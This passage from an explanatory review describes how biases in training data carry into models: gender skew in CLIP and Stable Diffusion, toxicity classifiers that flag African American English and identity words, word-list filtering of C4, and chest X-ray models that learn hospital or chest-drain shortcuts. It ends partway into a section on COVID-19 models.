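The team also tested two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a text prompt. They prompted each version with "A picture of a" followed by each of 3,710 words, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, or 742,000 across both versions. A usable picture showed exactly one person, whom InternVL3 could label male or female. The share of women in the generated pictures followed the share in LAION-400M, with an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M served as a stand-in for its real training data.

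### What "60–70%" means

The summary of the paper says that co-occurrence in the data can "linearly explain" 60–70% of the models' gender bias, and the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference keeps that wording. It is easy to misread. R² compares the errors of the best straight line with the total spread of the scores:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line ÷ sum of squared distances from the average score)

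An R² of 0.65 means that the line accounts for 65% of the variance in the model's scores from one word to another. It describes how well the data predicts which words lean further towards women or men, and has no bearing on how large the lean is. Three invented models make the difference plain:

| Word | Women in training pictures | Model that copies the data | Model that exaggerates it | Model that leans towards men |
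| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sailor | 20% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Client | 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 100% | 65% |

All three models have an R² of 1 because a straight line converts the training percentages into each model's percentages without error. The real models do seem to lean towards men. Words that appeared about equally often with men and women in the training data tended to be closer to men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for many words that had appeared mostly with women.

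Girrbach and colleagues trained no models on altered data, so the figure doesn't show that data caused 60–70% of the bias, or that balancing the counts would remove that much. The CLIP models learned about nurses only from their training pairs, so in some sense the data must be responsible for everything they learned. But the study didn't test whether the count of women and men itself matters or merely correlates with subtler features of the pictures and captions. Training choices matter too. Al Sahili and colleagues found that a larger image network reduced gender skew in OpenAI's CLIP but increased it in the LAION models.

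The remaining 30–40% does not measure bias amplification either, partly because some of it is noise. An estimate of 50% women from 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a word that just reaches the cut-off of 100 captions may have fewer usable images than that. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points. The team suspects that indirect links account for some of the rest. For example, a word may seldom appear with women but often appear beside another word that is frequently used with them.

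Predictions were worse within narrow groups of words. Among 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between gender bias in the data and in the model was positive but low. Every crime word except "felony" leaned male in both. The counts therefore separate "sailor" from "nurse" well but are a poor guide to which crime words lean more male than others.

For race, the transfer test was inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who are not White. Black people make up about 7% of the boxes, so 100 labelled people would include only about seven Black people, and fewer from each smaller group. The audit shows that crime words appear unusually often with Black and Middle Eastern people, but nobody has yet shown that these counts predict how a model treats them. Nor has anyone traced the "criminal" labels that CLIP models gave to Black men's faces to the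 training data. Girrbach and colleagues suggest experiments with rebalanced data.

### When prompts differ from captions

R² does not show whether image generators amplify the skew in their data, as some classifiers do, so that requires a separate test. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 captions from the English part of LAION-5B and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification much as Zhao and colleagues had for classifiers, by how much further the generated images were from an equal gender split than the training images were.

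Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model generated, so the model amplified the bias by 15 percentage points. Version 1.4 amplified bias by an average of 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts.

But many training captions mention gender, while the prompts did not. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images. Some words also had different meanings in the captions and the generated images. "President" in a caption often meant the head of a company or an association, but the model drew heads of state, often American ones.

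Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
| --- | --- |
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
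| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly by design, since a prompt containing "female mechanic" nearly always yields a woman. For captions without gender words, it was 2.05. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. After both adjustments, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Prompts for a portrait of an attorney produced mostly men, while prompts for an attorney at work produced mostly women.

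This is strong evidence that most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike things. But it doesn't help someone who types "engineer" and gets men in nine images out of ten. The study also excluded any occupation that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the generated images. It would have left out an occupation with 55% women in the data and 30% in the output, although Girrbach and colleagues later saw this sort of shift towards men.

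The finding also matters for their transfer test, which used every caption containing a word, whether or not the caption mentioned gender. If mentions of gender pull the data towards an equal split by different amounts for different words, they obscure the relationship between the data and the models' bias, and counts from captions without gender words might predict that bias better.

### Using biased models to find bias

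Both studies use models to label people as men or women, which is circular if the labelling model shares the associations under study. InternVL3 helped to label LAION-400M and also labelled the people in Stable Diffusion's images. If it labels any unclear figure in a hard hat as a man, "builder" will look more male in both the dataset and the generated images, and the correlation will rise without any real link between the training data and Stable Diffusion's output.

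Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models leaned towards "male" when a worker's gender was hidden. This gives some reason for concern, because the four models they tested included an earlier InternVL and a version of LLaVA-1.6. LLaVA called 73% of the preschool teachers male and InternVL called 53% male, although 97% of US preschool teachers are women. Changing the clothing from blue to pink substantially weakened the male signal in the models' internal representations.

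The danger is smaller when a model may decline to answer. InternVL was one of three models that almost never mentioned gender unless told to guess, but LLaVA described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men. Girrbach and colleagues offered "unclear" as an answer and mostly used labels that three models agreed on, which should have removed many such guesses. R² also stayed at 0.57 or above on outside picture sets that the team had not labelled itself, which is reassuring, although the labels for the training data still came from their classifier.

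Automatic gender detectors give mixed results when checked against human judgement. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, had two people label 6,000 generated images and compared seven detectors with those labels. In about 12% of the images, the labellers could not determine a gender, usually because there was no face or more than one person. The detectors often assigned one anyway. One detector counted an image only if CLIP assigned a gender with at least 90% confidence. It discarded 81% of the clear images and overstated one generator's bias by 27%.

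Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP with the same 90% cut-off, but first used a face detector to remove images without exactly one face. Lyu and colleagues found that combining face detection with CLIP worked best, coming within about 1% of the human result. The cut-off could still distort individual percentages. It is less likely to explain the fall from 12.57 to 0.68, because the same procedure labelled the images throughout.

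Classifiers have scored much higher on easier images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that two common classifiers were 95–96% accurate on race and over 99% on gender. The test images were generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", which tend to produce unmistakable examples. A classifier can do well on these images and still guess badly when a face is turned away.

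Large differences are harder to dismiss as labelling errors. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the racial mix of faces from eight image generators with that of the world population. In the most extreme case, 81% of the faces would have had to change category to match the world population's mix. Errors could explain some of the smaller differences, but a classifier would have to be wrong most of the time, and consistently in one direction, to produce an 81% mismatch. For the same reason, the 57% excess of men in crime captions is a more reliable finding than the 13% excess of South Asians.

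### Starting from the model

The transfer test needs a list of words, gender labels and access to the training data. *SPELUNKA*, which Cassandra Parent and colleagues published in October 2026, describes a tool that needs none of these. It analyzes which pictures a model favors to look for associations nobody has predicted.

The user supplies a query, such as "person", and a collection of relevant pictures. One model writes a caption for each picture, and another extracts details from the captions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt", and merges words with the same meaning. The model under test then ranks all the pictures by how well they match the query. For each detail, the tool takes the percentage of top-ranked pictures whose captions mention it and subtracts the percentage for the whole collection. In the main results, Parent and colleagues report differences of at least five percentage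 points whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

They tried the tool on FairFace, a set of face photographs, with AIMv2, a model that, like CLIP, matches images with text. The query "good" brought up a disproportionate number of smiling faces. When they removed the component for smiling from the model's representation, the share of smiles among the top results returned to normal. For the query "person", Asian women were over-represented by 18.7 points and Asian men by 16.9. On a second set of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare went in the same direction, which suggests that most come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

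Earlier research might have led an auditor to look for the opposite. Girrbach and colleagues report that Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP treats White people as the default "person". Yet with the same query, one of OpenAI's CLIP models also ranked Asian faces higher, by 6 to 7 points. The results may not conflict, because Wolfe and Caliskan compared several captions for one picture, while the tool compares many pictures for one query.

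Since a model writes the captions, the problem of circularity returns. Parent and colleagues show that a captioner's errors need not reverse a result:

observed difference = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

Suppose that 60% of the top pictures and 40% of all pictures show a smile. A captioner that detects 80% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10% of the other pictures will report smiles in 52% of the top pictures and 38% of all pictures. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, but the top pictures still have the higher rate.

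The formula assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rate in the top pictures as in the rest. This assumption may fail if the captioner and the tested model share an association. For example, if smiles appeared in 40% of pictures in both groups, but the captioner detected 90% of them in the top pictures and 80% overall, the tool would report a 4-point difference where none existed. Parent and colleagues obtained similar results with three captioners, which makes a quirk of one model less likely to be the cause but does not rule out a bias common to all three.

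They also ran the tool on Waterbirds, where it extracted "water", "ocean" and "trees" from the test pictures. This shows that the tool can name the relevant backgrounds without labels. It is weaker evidence that the tool can detect a model's reliance on those backgrounds, because the reported result is how often they appear, not how the model ranks them. As with REVISE, people still have to judge which associations are harmful.

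## Toxic-language data: dialect and identity words mistaken for abuse

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments, and auditors use them too, as Birhane and colleagues did when they counted hateful captions in LAION. These classifiers learn from datasets of comments that people have labelled. Some of these datasets have mostly correct labels but an unbalanced sample, while others have incorrect labels, which are harder to fix.

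### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company that runs the toxicity-scoring service Perspective. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

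To find out why, the researchers listed 51 identity words and counted how often they appeared. Some of the results were:

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| Homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| White | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

"Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, a sixfold difference (a PMI of about 2.6). In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar rate, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%), so a classifier that flagged all of them would be right more often than not. The classifier learned the word as a shortcut because the collection had too few comments that used it neutrally. This could have happened even if the raters had labelled every comment correctly.

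Ordinary test comments would hide this shortcut, since they come from the same pages. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [word]", and filled them with each identity word. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that a classifier flags, and here it should be the same for every word. They added up the departures from the overall rate:

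false positive equality difference = Σ |overall FPR − FPR for the word|

To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing the worst-affected words. This brought the toxic share of texts containing each word into line with that of the whole collection. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They did not label the passages because they assumed encyclopaedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 examples found that 99.5% were. For comparison, they trained another set of models with 4,620 random passages instead.

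| Training data | False positive equality difference | AUC on templates | AUC on ordinary comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original comments | 74.13 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| With identity-word passages | 52.94 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

This is unusually direct evidence of propagation, because the researchers changed only the data and the random passages did not help. The repair was partial. The published figures presumably add up the ten models the researchers trained on each version of the data, since the sum for one model and 51 words cannot exceed 51. If so, the average word's rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and 10 points after it. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, later reported that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some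 people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless.

### Dialect in labelled tweets

The Wikipedia repair needs a list of words, which can't fully capture a dialect such as African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar. Many but not all Black Americans use AAE, as do some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, a score of 95%.

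Twitter accounts rarely state the user's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet with a model that other researchers had built in 2016. Those researchers had matched about 60 million tweets with known locations to census figures for the neighbourhood and learned which words were associated with its racial make-up. For a new tweet, the model gives separate probabilities that the language is AAE, White-aligned, Hispanic or another variety.

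Sap and colleagues compared these probabilities with the labels in two widely used collections, both labelled by crowdworkers from the text alone. In the first, with 24,783 tweets, the probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the second, with about 100,000 tweets, it correlated with "abusive" at 0.35. These correlations barely changed when the researchers left out any one term, so no single word explained them.

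They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors:

| Error | AAE | White-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First collection: wrongly called "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: wrongly passed as "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection: wrongly called "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly passed as "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged too much AAE and missed too much abuse in White-aligned English. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The first classifier's accuracy was 94.3% on the AAE tweets and only 87.5% on the White-aligned ones, presumably because the crowdworkers had labeled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier did the same.

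The pattern also held for new tweets, including 5.4 million by people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, the first classifier gave tweets by African American authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for White authors. This result does not depend on the dialect model, but it does assume, as Sap and colleagues state, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

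### What annotators know about the author

The correlation alone does not establish that the labels were wrong, since the tweets in AAE might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group of crowdworkers saw only the text. A second group also saw the dialect that the model had estimated, and a third saw the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated every tweet. For the tweets in AAE, the shares of "yes" answers were:

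| Information given | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly changed whether the workers themselves took offence.

However, the experiment tested more than the effect of information, because the second and third groups were also told that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", and were given examples. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have done what the instructions implied, or may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of workers were White, so speakers of the dialect might not have given the same lower ratings. Still, the same tweets got quite different labels depending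 on what the annotators had read beforehand, and the annotators of the original collections had read nothing about dialect.

### Why more labels of the same kind would not help

Suppose speakers of a dialect would find 10 of every 100 tweets offensive, and annotators who don't know the dialect mark those 10 and another 20. A model can estimate the annotators' rate to within about 3 percentage points from 1,000 labelled tweets, and to within a tenth of a point from a million. Both estimates centre on 30% rather than the speakers' 10%, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

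Testing makes the problem worse because the same annotators normally label the test tweets. A developer comparing scores would wrongly choose a model that copied the annotators perfectly, which would score 100%, over one that agreed perfectly with the dialect's speakers, which would score 80%.

The Wikipedia repair avoided this problem because the added passages were harmless regardless of what the raters thought. AAE text with reliable labels is not as easy to obtain.

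### Five datasets with different annotators

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) extended the test to five collections of tweets. Davidson had helped make one of them, the smaller of the two that Sap and colleagues used. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each collection and applied it to tweets by people who, according to the same dialect model, wrote mostly in either Black-aligned or White-aligned language.

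| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers (16,849 tweets) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Activists (6,909) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers (24,783) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers (20,360) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers (91,951) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

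Davidson's own collection had the largest gap. The one clear exception to the pattern was in the first collection, where the classifier gave the label "racism" more often to White-aligned tweets (0.3% against 0.1%). Most racist examples in that collection were anti-Muslim.

Part of each gap may come from vocabulary. A form of the N-word that many Black Americans use among themselves was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, most gaps shrank but did not disappear, and a few reversed. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest collection labeled the Black-aligned ones hate speech 2.7 times as often as the others.

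Hiring better annotators may not solve the problem. The annotators in the activists' row were feminists and anti-racism campaigners, yet the classifier trained on their labels still flagged Black-aligned tweets for sexism twice as often. Sampling may be partly to blame. The makers of all five collections found tweets at least partly by searching for suspicious keywords, which can bring in a lot of AAE from people who use those words harmlessly.

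The study is not a fully independent replication of the work of Sap and colleagues, because it shares the dialect model and two of its five datasets with that work. Davidson and colleagues warn that the dialect model may rely on words that annotators associate with abuse, which would inflate the gaps. They could not rule this out because they had no tweets with reliable labels for both race and abuse.

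### Correcting the model or correcting the labels

Relabelling tens of thousands of tweets is expensive, so developers would prefer a training method that teaches the model to ignore the misleading cues. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried two such methods in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using about 86,000 tweets from the larger collection that Sap and colleagues had used. They started with RoBERTa-large, a strong language model for its time. After ordinary training it was 94.2% accurate, but it flagged 64.7% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words.

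One approach trains two models together. The first receives only the suspect features, such as the number of swear words or the estimated dialect, and the second receives the whole tweet. Because the first model accounts for what the suspect features can predict, training encourages the second to learn other patterns. Developers then keep only the second. When the suspect features were swear words, accuracy dropped to 89.7%, and the model flagged 14.0% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority group, up from 10.2%.

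The other approach discards the examples that are easiest to classify and trains on the remaining third. The best version reduced the correlation between swear words and toxic labels from 0.67 to 0.58, but the resulting model flagged harmless swearing about as often as before. A model trained on only the easy examples, where the correlation was higher (0.77), flagged harmless swearing less often, though it performed worse overall. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a weaker correlation in the data will produce a fairer model.

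Dialect bias was even harder to reduce, and the "debiased" models still disproportionately flagged tweets by Black authors. Faulty labels would explain this, because both approaches treat the labels as correct and try to change how the model predicts them. Discarding two thirds of the tweets leaves the labels on the rest unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the labels. They had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into White-aligned English, and relabelled the original as harmless if a classifier judged the translation harmless. A model trained on the new labels associated the dialect with toxicity less than the debiased models did. The researchers present this as a proof of concept. A translation can lose an insult as easily as a harmless swear word, and the classifier learned from the old labels, so people who speak the dialect would be better judges.

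### Filters that decide what the next model reads

Misreading dialect as abuse can also affect models trained without toxicity labels, because developers remove offensive text before they train a language model. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited this step for C4, the web-text collection that Google researchers used to train the T5 language model. C4's makers had discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This filter reduced the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million.

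Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this filter and compared the two versions. They assigned each page to its most likely dialect with the model built from tweets:

| Estimated dialect | Pages removed by the word list |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the pages were in AAE. The auditors also used PMI to measure which identity words were most associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were much more strongly associated with it than words for race or ethnicity.

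Much of the removed text was what the makers had wanted to remove. But in a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the auditors judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Software also sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all.

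The dialect figures are less certain. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) recounted the AAE pages in both versions of C4 and found a similar removal rate, about 37%. But when three native speakers read a sample of the pages that the dialect model had selected, they found features of the dialect in at most 45% of the pages in any range of model confidence, and in only 23% where the model was most confident. Many pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The word list removed the pages the model selected at a high rate, but the rate for real AAE could be higher or lower than 42%.

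Developers have since moved from word lists to trained filters, some of them trained on toxicity labels. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than White-aligned English. They selected the texts with the same dialect model, at the high confidence levels where it had performed worst on C4, so some of this gap may come from the filters removing junk pages. In a second test with text of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of conversations in AAE over song lyrics and tweets. This is mildly reassuring, but few such transcripts are available online.

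Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to do worse on text from and about the groups missing from it. This is plausible, but no one in these audits tested it by training a language model on C4 with and without the removed pages.

### Traces that a dataset leaves in a model

Word associations from a dataset can persist in a model clearly enough to identify the dataset. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model's internal representation of each keyword aligns with each label. These measurements form a large table that serves as the model's fingerprint. To find out whether a developer used a certain dataset, an auditor trains a small reference model on that dataset alone and correlates its fingerprint with that of the developer's model.

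The researchers tested this on datasets for recognising emotions, identifying a writer's native language and classifying sentences from medical abstracts. On emotions, the method distinguished models trained on a dataset from models that were not, with an AUC of 0.98. It also beat the older methods on the medical text, but did slightly worse than the best of them on native-language identification, where the datasets shared fewer keywords.

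None of these datasets concerned toxicity, and the models had only 14 million parameters. The fingerprint also includes sensible associations, such as between cheerful words and happiness. The result therefore supports the general claim that a model keeps word associations peculiar to its training data, even when it has learned from several datasets at once. An auditor could try to find dialect words in a moderation model this way, but would need access to the model's internals and would have difficulty telling apart two datasets with similar quirks.

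### Current moderation systems

Many platforms are replacing older classifiers with large language models, and Perspective is closing down. The newer systems still make mistakes with dialect and identity words, though not always in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines the safety filters of image generators on five varieties of English. One filter gave harmless prompts much higher toxicity scores when they were in AAE, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful prompts in the same dialect. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are also about 4% less accurate on average for text in AAE, according to research that *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises.

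Reducing false alarms can also let more abuse through. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models flagged 33% of harmless items on average. Four models built for moderation all flagged fewer, but of these, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. One general-purpose model with few false alarms failed to flag a statement, free of slurs and swear words, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

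*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, on slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. It used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the systems or models reliably agreed with the community's labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.

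The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group. The comparison was less fair to Llama Guard 3 than to the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 returns only "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm, and Chance and Chang counted every "unsafe" as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although a post can be unsafe for other reasons. They asked the general-purpose models directly whether the slur was reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their verdicts. In the earlier work by Sap and colleagues, a few lines about dialect had a larger effect on human annotators.

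## Chest X-rays: models that recognise the hospital or the treatment instead of the disease

In a medical image, the pattern that misleads a model may be one that doctors ignore or cannot see, whereas anyone who reads a comment can see the identity word that misleads a toxicity classifier. Many of the best-studied examples come from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software labelled each image for 14 conditions based on the accompanying report. Researchers soon trained a model called CheXNet on the collection and said it could detect pneumonia as well as radiologists. Three later audits used the same images and found that high scores could come from clues other than disease.

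### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a model trained at some hospitals would work at others. To the NIH X-rays they added 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients who are too ill to move. Mount Sinai's labelling was also looser, because the software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

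The researchers trained the same type of network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. An internal test uses new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images, and an external test uses patients from elsewhere. The AUCs were:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
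| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on its internal test, but within either hospital it did about as well as a model trained only on that hospital's data. Its higher overall score came from comparing patients across hospitals.

The arithmetic shows how this works. AUC here compares random pairs of one pneumonia case and one X-ray without pneumonia. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Consider a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image without examining the lungs. It is right when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from NIH. When both images come from the same hospital they tie, which counts as half:

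AUC ≈ 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule. They had kept all of each patient's images in the same data split, so the network could not score well by recognising patients it had seen in training. But the test images had the same mixture of hospitals as the training images, so the hospital was still a useful clue. It was useless in Indiana, where the network's AUC fell to 0.815. The 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, but all of it lies below the network's score on the internal test images.

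A separate network could identify the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but covering the tokens would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

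Collecting all the data at one hospital would not necessarily help either. Another network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

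These tests show that the hospital is recognisable, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To find out, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
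| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As the rates diverged, the internal score rose and the external score fell. The rise is clear and is good evidence that the models used the hospital to make their predictions. The fall is less certain because the Indiana confidence intervals overlap. A developer who chose a model by its internal score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

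### A collapsed-lung model that did best on treated patients

External testing can expose a shortcut that works at only some hospitals, but it is much less useful for finding one that works everywhere, such as the presence of a chest drain. Doctors often insert this tube to treat a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model that detects drains would appear to detect collapsed lungs at almost any hospital.

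Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this pattern by reading a model's mistakes. They used a network that Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce CheXNet. A radiologist looked through its false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. ChestX-ray14 has no label for drains, so Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, added one to the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The team could then score the two groups separately:

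| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Eighty percent of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital that used the model to find urgent cases would be relying on it for untreated patients, the group on which it performed worst.

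The three figures are not quite consistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. They may have used different comparison images for each group. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the gap of 0.17 is large. But drains may not have caused the whole gap, because untreated cases may tend to be smaller and harder to see. Editing a drain into or out of an image would test the effect of drains more directly.

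Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem "hidden stratification", where a single label covers several kinds of case and a good average hides poor performance on one of them. This can happen without a shortcut. A hip-fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, of which there were just 38. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a model scored an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal implants but 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease, partly because the labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal.

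Experts can list such groups in advance and label the test set accordingly, but this misses any group they do not think of. Reading the errors, as the radiologist did, can reveal unexpected groups but may miss rare ones. The researchers also tried software that groups images by the model's internal representation. It separated cases with and without drains fairly well, but found nothing useful in MURA. Hospital records often do not reveal these groups either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have about patients.

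### COVID-19 models whose positives and negatives came from different places

Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia. But in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on data in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in that data.

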